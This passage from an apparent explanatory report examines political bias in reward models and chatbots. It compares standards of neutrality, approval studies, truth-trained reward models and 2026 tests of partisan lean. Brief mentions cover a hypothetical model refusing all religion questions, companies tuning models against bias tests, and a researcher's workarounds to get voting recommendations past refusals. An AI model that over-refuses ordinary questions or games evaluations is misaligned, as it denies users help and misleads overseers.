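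Enforcing such a limit takes a fair amount of data. If the repair changes 10% of the reward model's rankings, measuring one group's change in agreement to within two points takes about 960 independent comparisons. If each person judges 20 pairs, and one person's judgements are as similar to each other as in the earlier agreement-gap example, it takes about 1,900 comparisons, or 94 people. The developer should publish each group's agreement before and after the repair, with its margin of error, as well as the gap between groups.

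The audit should include cues that the repair never used. After training on "I am a woman.", the developer could test names, pronouns, earlier conversation and text by AAL speakers, and compare each result with the one from before the repair. Some tests should ask for an opinion about a group and others should require a choice, since open and hidden bias can change in different directions. Neutral statements such as "I am a tenant." would show whether the repair had created a penalty for personal details in general.

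A second reward model should receive the same extra training without the fairness term. Any improvement that appears in both models comes from the extra training or from lost accuracy, not from the repair. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Finally, the developer should train copies of one language model on the original reward, the repaired reward and the control reward, and compare their outputs with those of the untrained model. Kumar et al., Li et al. and Choi et al. all stopped before this step. Members of each group should judge the answers, because a language model may share the bias being tested. They should not know which model wrote each answer, and they should rate helpfulness as well as fairness. A model that refuses every question mentioning religion will produce few stereotypes about Muslims, but it will also refuse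 to tell a Muslim when Ramadan starts.

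## Which standard an unbiased reward should meet

People can accept every number in an audit and still disagree about whether a reward model is biased. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026), Americans rated chatbots' answers on 20 contested issues. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 out of 1 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Someone who thinks both sides should be equally satisfied will call that a liberal bias. Someone who cares most about accuracy will first want to know whether the answers were true. Others might accept the gap if most of the public sides with the liberals. More data would not settle the disagreement, because these people want the reward to do different things.

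### Candidate standards and their conflicts

Under equal agreement, a reward model's rankings of answers match those of each group's members equally often, so the agreement gap is zero. The best argument for this standard is that a developer can apply it without deciding who is right. One strange result is that a reward model could meet it if it always favoured the liberal answer on abortion and the conservative answer on taxes. Its rankings would match those of liberals and conservatives equally often over the two topics, even though it favoured one side on each.

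A developer could instead match the population's opinions, which surveys can measure and the developer does not choose. This can conflict with equal agreement. Barmettler (2026), in *Invisible coalition partner*, compared language models' choices on Swiss referendums with the results. GPT-5.4 matched 97.9% of the outcomes and Grok 60.4%. GPT-5.4 has almost no bias when judged by what the population decided. But the models agreed most with two centrist parties, Die Mitte and the FDP, and less with the Social Democrats and the Greens. A Green voter who wanted equal agreement would object, and no model could meet both standards, because a model that matches the results must often disagree with a party that often loses referendums.

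Matching opinion also goes wrong when most people are mistaken about a fact, which is the best argument for accuracy. A user who asks whether a vaccine is safe needs the right answer, however unpopular it is. But accuracy conflicts with equal approval whenever the evidence favours one side, and it leaves open the many questions that facts can't settle, such as whether higher pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others. Stray (2025) also points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that there are plenty of ways to deceive people using only facts.

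Fixed principles written by experts don't shift with public opinion, so they can protect an unpopular minority, and anyone can read and criticise them. They can also go against most people's judgement, as the safety experts' verdicts did in many of the DICES conversations. Experts probably deserve more weight on a question about drug doses, but it is hard to see what would make someone an expert on whether abortion should be legal. Public-input exercises let members of the public write the principles, which helps with that problem but gives up some expertise.

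Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, though developers can approximate it. These conflicts support the claim that it isn't feasible. A developer's promise of an "unbiased" reward means very little unless the developer also names the standard the reward should meet.

### Maximum equal approval

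For contested questions, Stray proposes that the chatbot give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage of each side approving. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

Take the two answers about the minimum wage again, with invented approval rates:

| | Answer A, which gives both sides | Answer B, which recommends the raise |
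| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval among supporters of the raise | 60% | 80% |
| Approval among opponents | 60% | 40% |
| Difference between the sides | 0 points | 40 points |
| Overall approval if the sides are equal in size | 60% | 60% |
| Overall approval if 70% of people support the raise | 60% | 68% |

Maximum equal approval selects A. Overall approval can't distinguish between the answers when the two sides are equal in size, and it favours B once supporters outnumber opponents. Equal agreement can't choose between them either, because most supporters would presumably rank B higher and most opponents A, so either ranking would match the majority view on only one side.

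Equal approval alone would be a poor rule, because an answer that only 20% of each side liked would also have a difference of zero. Stray and colleagues therefore discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they pick the one with the smallest difference in approval between the sides. If a developer found an answer C with 66% approval from supporters and 63% from opponents, C would replace A because both sides like C better, even though their approval of it differs by three points.

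With only a few answers to choose from, the exact definition of imbalance can matter. Suppose the frontier consists of one answer approved by 60% of one side and 80% of the other, and a second approved by 70% and 59%. A rule that minimizes the difference in approval would select the second answer, where the gap is 11 points rather than 20. A rule that maximizes approval on the less satisfied side would select the first, because 60% is higher than 59%. In theory the two rules agree if the developer can keep adjusting the answer, and Stray and colleagues found that the choice between them made little difference in their data.

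Stray also rejects a simpler idea, training a chatbot never to change anyone's political views. Such a chatbot would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop users from changing their minds.

A developer could turn maximum equal approval into a reward by training a model to predict each side's approval of an answer and using the lower prediction as the score. This resembles the max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues but scores each prompt separately, so an answer on abortion that favors one side can't offset an answer on taxes that favors the other.

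### Approval ratings from 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on issues that depend on values, such as gun control, abortion and a $15 minimum wage. They took ten prompts per issue from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five chatbots answered each prompt normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

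The scores below run from 0 (strongly disagree with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strongly agree). The last column gives the share of issues on which each type of answer came out as the maximum-equal-approval choice among the eight:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Chosen on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% of issues |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
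| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The liberal lean in ratings of the four default models is probably a response to what the models wrote, rather than a result of conservatives distrusting AI more and rating every chatbot lower. In the table, conservatives and liberals gave nearly the same score to an answer that took their own side, and nearly the same score to the balanced answer.

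Grok's result best illustrates why equal averages are not enough. Its two scores were almost identical, but it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion and affirmative action, and conservative on others, such as deportation and taxing the wealthy. It reached the Pareto frontier on only 5% of issues. An audit that reported only the average difference would have ranked it as the least biased default model, level with the balanced answer.

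Each side's approval was about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an answer giving its own view. The drop was small on average but much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." People who feel that way object to including the other side at all, so careful wording will not fix the problem.

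A score of 0.68 is also modest, since 0.5 means neutral and 0.75 means "agree". The winners on individual issues are uncertain. Each type of answer had an average of about 93 raters per side per issue. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error on one side's score is about 0.05, which is larger than many of the differences between answers. The averages over 20 issues are much more precise.

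Stray and colleagues leave the question of how approval relates to truth for future work. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push chatbots towards accuracy. Even if that happens, the method can't catch a falsehood that both sides believe.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a number of positions, k, and guaranteeing a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With three positions, a group needs a third of the population to be guaranteed one. A small group that qualifies as a side gets as much weight as a large one, which protects it, but a religious minority of 5% might never qualify.

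### A left lean after training on true statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that choosing accuracy as the standard didn't make political lean fade. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was larger in the larger models, though these also differed in their training data.

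The team then trained its own reward models to score true statements above false ones. It trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, on each of four datasets: science questions, facts drawn from Wikipedia, questions designed to provoke false answers, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

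The lean varied a good deal by topic. Adding the overall and topic-specific terms in the team's regression gives the difference between right-leaning and left-leaning statements. For the truth-trained models, this difference was −0.23 on labour unions, +0.15 on the death penalty and effectively zero (−0.01) on the minimum wage. The ordinary reward models, whose figures are on a different scale, had a clear left lean on the minimum wage (−0.60) and a slight right lean on taxes (+0.13).

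Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the datasets. It made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean appeared even after they removed what they found. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as more use of "not". They tested this by training a very simple model that saw only short word sequences. A shared style could explain the result for the machine-written facts, but not for the other three datasets.

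Several explanations for the left lean remain. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote every political statement, and may have written the left-leaning ones more clearly or put fewer doubtful claims in them. All 12 combinations used Pythia and the same statements, so a quirk in either would affect every result, which makes 11 out of 12 weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia may also have learned to associate left-leaning views with factual prose in pretraining. Repeating the test with statements written by people from each side would help, as would training comparison models for a goal unrelated to truth, such as correct spelling. Without those comparison models, the experiment can't show that learning truth, rather than reward training in general, produced the lean.

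On some topics, the higher score may be correct. If a left-leaning statement about climate change is more accurate than the right-leaning one paired with it, a reward model that scores them equally fails the accuracy standard. This defence of unequal scores is much weaker for labour unions, where most of the dispute is about values.

### Slant as users see it

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of anonymous answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, users perceived nearly all the models' responses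 as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Both parties agree, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. Still, people can perceive a slant in an accurate answer, and a developer who softened every such answer would sacrifice accuracy to appear balanced. Low slant doesn't guarantee high approval either, since Stray and colleagues note that a refusal may have no slant and still please nobody.

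Adding an instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, and users reported greater satisfaction. So the models could already write answers that people found more neutral, but their training had given them a different default. A developer could change part of that default without changing the reward model.

### What companies and the US government have chosen

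Anthropic's political-bias test, published in 2025, gives a chatbot pairs of prompts, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and grades how evenly it treats them. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* lists scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

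This is a fixed principle, equal treatment of mirrored requests, and a chatbot could meet it while failing other principles. A chatbot that wrote equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage would do well on the test, but it might still recommend the raise to anyone who asked a neutral question. In this case the methods roughly agree, since GPT and Llama also had the largest leans in the approval ratings, although Stray and colleagues tested a newer version of GPT.

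OpenAI and Meta have published evaluations too, and Stray and colleagues say that companies have tuned their models against such tests. They object that all the company tests use a single left-right scale, with no human raters and no rigorous definition of "bias" or "neutral". The single scale is a real limitation because, in their survey, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether someone was liberal or conservative overall.

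The US government has set a standard through its purchasing. A White House order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", called for ideologically neutral AI from contractors, and the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 that December. According to Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, all AI that federal agencies buy must satisfy two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The second is ideological neutrality, which means the AI must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't encode ideological judgements. The memorandum gave agencies a deadline in March 2026.

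These principles combine two of the standards above, which can conflict. If a supplier trained a reward model only on true and false statements and it still leaned left, the supplier could claim to meet the first but could still fail the second. Whether it failed would depend largely on whether the agency measured neutrality by equal scores, equal approval or equal treatment.

### Tests of political lean in 2026

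The Washington Post tested leading chatbots on political questions, as Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reported in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot that Gab presents as conservative, leaned left more often than not. Google replied that it builds Gemini to avoid favouring any ideology, and Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions*.

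The Post's figure for GPT-5.5 and the 12-point gap in approval for GPT-5.4 come from tests that measure different things, though the Post's figure sounds much worse. The Post checked whether an answer contained arguments from both sides, and an answer can leave out one side's arguments and still get a lukewarm rating from that side.

In October the research studio Convovo tried something blunter. It asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts:

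| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Most frequent party among those choices | Democratic, 1,082 (97%) | Republican, 952 (92%) |

As a share of all answers, including refusals, the figures are 75% for GPT and 66% for Grok. A forced choice also reveals little about how strong a preference is. A model that slightly favours one party in every race will name that party nearly every time, much as RLHF can turn a 60/40 split among evaluators into 98/2.

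OpenAI objected to the test when TechCrunch reported it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time, OpenAI's GPT Picked Democrats 97%* (2026), a spokesperson said the researchers had used a developer interface and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell users how to vote. The researchers had also found that both companies' consumer apps declined, though Convovo's leader, Tapan Parikh, later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from them.

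The objection fairly describes what most people see, but it doesn't explain why a model with no lean would pick the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, as GPT did, or the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, as Grok did. Both models failed badly at matching the population. If the standard is equal approval instead, the consumer apps' refusals may be the better answer, and a comparison of the candidates may be better still.

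The source of the lean seems to differ between the two models. When Convovo turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, but GPT did so in only 43 races. In an earlier sample of 30 races without search, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. The conclusion about Grok is less secure, because the rerun changed two things and Grok's developer interface adds text that the researchers couldn't see. If it is right, an audit of Grok's reward model might find nothing wrong, because the lean would enter after training.

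Grok's apparent politics depend heavily on the test. It leaned left in the Post's test, came out even in the approval ratings and chose Republicans in Convovo's test. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study of more than 3,100 questions, in which Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left. These tests used different versions of Grok as well as different tasks. Forum AI also found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of all answers about elections and nearly 52% of Grok's. A chatbot could reduce its factual errors without reducing its political bias, or the reverse.

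Complaints from both political sides use this kind of evidence selectively. In KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), the former White House staffer Nicholas Elliot says that ChatGPT's model answers nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments. That overstates the Post's figure of 80%, though several independent tests also found a left lean. Elliot wants models to put truth and accuracy first, which is a different standard from the one the Post applied. From the left, The New Republic complains that a Federal Trade Commission statement on AI names only Anthropic as a company that might distort its outputs for ideological reasons. The magazine says the statement cites a news story about one employee and mentions xAI, Grok's developer, only in a footnote. Convovo's results support equal scrutiny of Grok, but a regulator's uneven treatment of the two companies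 is not evidence of how far either company's chatbot leans.

The test closest to ordinary use took place just before the November election. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 people in five states who asked the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory feature on and off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly through what they emphasised. This shift is tiny and is based on ratings by two language models, so it needs confirming.

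If the shift is real, equal approval is an incomplete standard. Democrats and Republicans might each be a little happier with answers that lean their way, so personalisation could raise approval on both sides and keep it equal. Stray wanted equal approval so that opposing sides would have a source they could both trust. To protect that shared trust, an auditor would have to show each side the answers the other receives.
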